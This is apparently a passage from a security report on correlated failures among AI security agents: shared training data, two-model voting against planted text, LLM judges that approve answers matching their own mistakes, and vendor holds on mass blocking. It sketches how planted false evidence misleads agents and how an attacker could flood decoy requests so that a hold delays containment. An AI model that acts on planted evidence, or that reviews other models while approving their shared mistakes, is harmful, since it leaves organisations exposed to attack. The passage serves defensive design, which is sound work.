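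Software versions that sometimes fail together can still be safer than one version alone, so diversity can help despite Knight and Leveson's result. But because the failures aren't independent, nobody should calculate the benefit by multiplying the failure rates. The benefit is also hard to measure. Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can make any set of models look independent, so a vendor's claim that its models fail independently means little without the baseline used to measure it.

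#### What shared data rules out

*Monoculture Robust Learning* shows mathematically when training more models on the same data can make it less likely that they are all wrong about the same case. When the errors come from randomness in the training method, and the method is accurate enough on that case and stable across samples of data, then on most samples the chance that all the models are wrong falls exponentially as their number grows.

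Adding models doesn't help if the training data lacks the necessary information. Suppose a group makes up 1% of a lender's applicants. A random sample of 100 applicants has about a 37% chance of including nobody from the group, and every model trained on that sample may then reject members of the group. With 500 applicants, the chance falls below 1%. The paper proves that in the worst case only more data can reduce this kind of shared error, and concludes that running several models "provides false security unless backed by genuinely independent data streams".

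The proof concerns missing training data, whereas an attacker who plants false evidence corrupts what agents read after training. The same reasoning still suggests that agents need different evidence as well as different models. For example, one agent could examine the suspicious file while another sees only the organization's past connections to the domain, and the organization would block the domain only if both agents supported it. This proposal has no published test.

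### When a second model's vote helps

An organization could require two models to agree before it blocks anything important. Suppose planted text misleads each model 20% of the time. Both would fail about 10% of the time if their errors had the correlation of 0.40 that Begin and colleagues found between model families. That is a worthwhile reduction, but the rate would be 4% if the errors were independent.

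The second vote also stops some correct actions. If each model detects 90% of real attacks and the correlation is again 0.40, about 85% of real attacks are detected by both. The organization therefore responds correctly to about five fewer of every hundred real attacks than it would with one model.

A vote between two models helps most when one makes a random error or follows an instruction that the other ignores, and least when both receive the same convincing but false information. For example, if the sandbox report shows malware contacting the payment company and neither model checks anything else, both may vote to block the company.

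Asking a second model to grade the first one's answer has a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues tested models as judges and found that they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers themselves. As a result, the judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company. They also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they rejected correct answers to questions they would have got wrong. A cheap reviewing model might therefore approve a shared mistake and reject a correct containment action.

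### How an attacker could use a hold

Any rule that stops a suspected mass false alarm can also protect a real attack. Suppose a criminal controls malware through a popular file-sharing service. Before using the malware at one company, the criminal sends thousands of other companies harmless programs that contact the same service. The security agents at all these companies ask to block the service, and the vendor holds their requests for review, including the one from the company under attack. If the review takes 15 minutes, the criminal has 15 more minutes to steal data.

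The vendor can limit this advantage by holding only the action that many customers share. The company under attack could still isolate the infected machine or disable the stolen account based on its own evidence. It could also override the hold if a person there accepts the risk.

The vendor also has to decide what happens to held actions if nobody finishes the review in time. An attacker who keeps the reviewers busy can cause the outage if the actions then go ahead, or avoid containment if they stay on hold. It seems safer to keep the hold for a widely used service and alert each customer, because customers can still act locally, but to let the blocks go ahead for a newly created domain.

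Repeated false alarms could wear down the vendor's reviewers. Their review also creates a new source of shared error, since one wrong decision affects every customer. An attacker might try to deceive those few people instead of thousands of agents. Nobody appears to have tested how well such a hold would resist deliberate abuse.

### Who would have to act

| Who | What they can see | What they can do | Status |
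|---|---|---|---|
| Feed operator | Who submitted an entry and what other contributors reported, but often not what subscribers did with it | Require more sightings, exempt shared services, withdraw entries | In use, with different rules on each platform |
| Security vendor | Actions by its own customers' agents, if the agents report them | Hold or stagger an action that many agents request | Proposed for agents |
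| Customer | Its own records and which suppliers it needs, but not what other organizations are doing | Require approval, list its suppliers, make blocks expire | Approval is in use; expiry on shared services is proposed |
| Blocked company | A sudden loss of traffic from many customers | Alert customers, vendors and feed operators | Possible now, but slow |

Cross-customer detection is harder when organizations use different products. If the 300 affected organizations were split evenly among 30 vendors, each vendor would see only ten requests and might consider them normal. The vendors could pool their counts by sharing only the action, its target and the time, much as CrowdSec's contributors do. But the shared count would need protection against false reports, because an attacker who inflated it could trigger a hold at every vendor at once.
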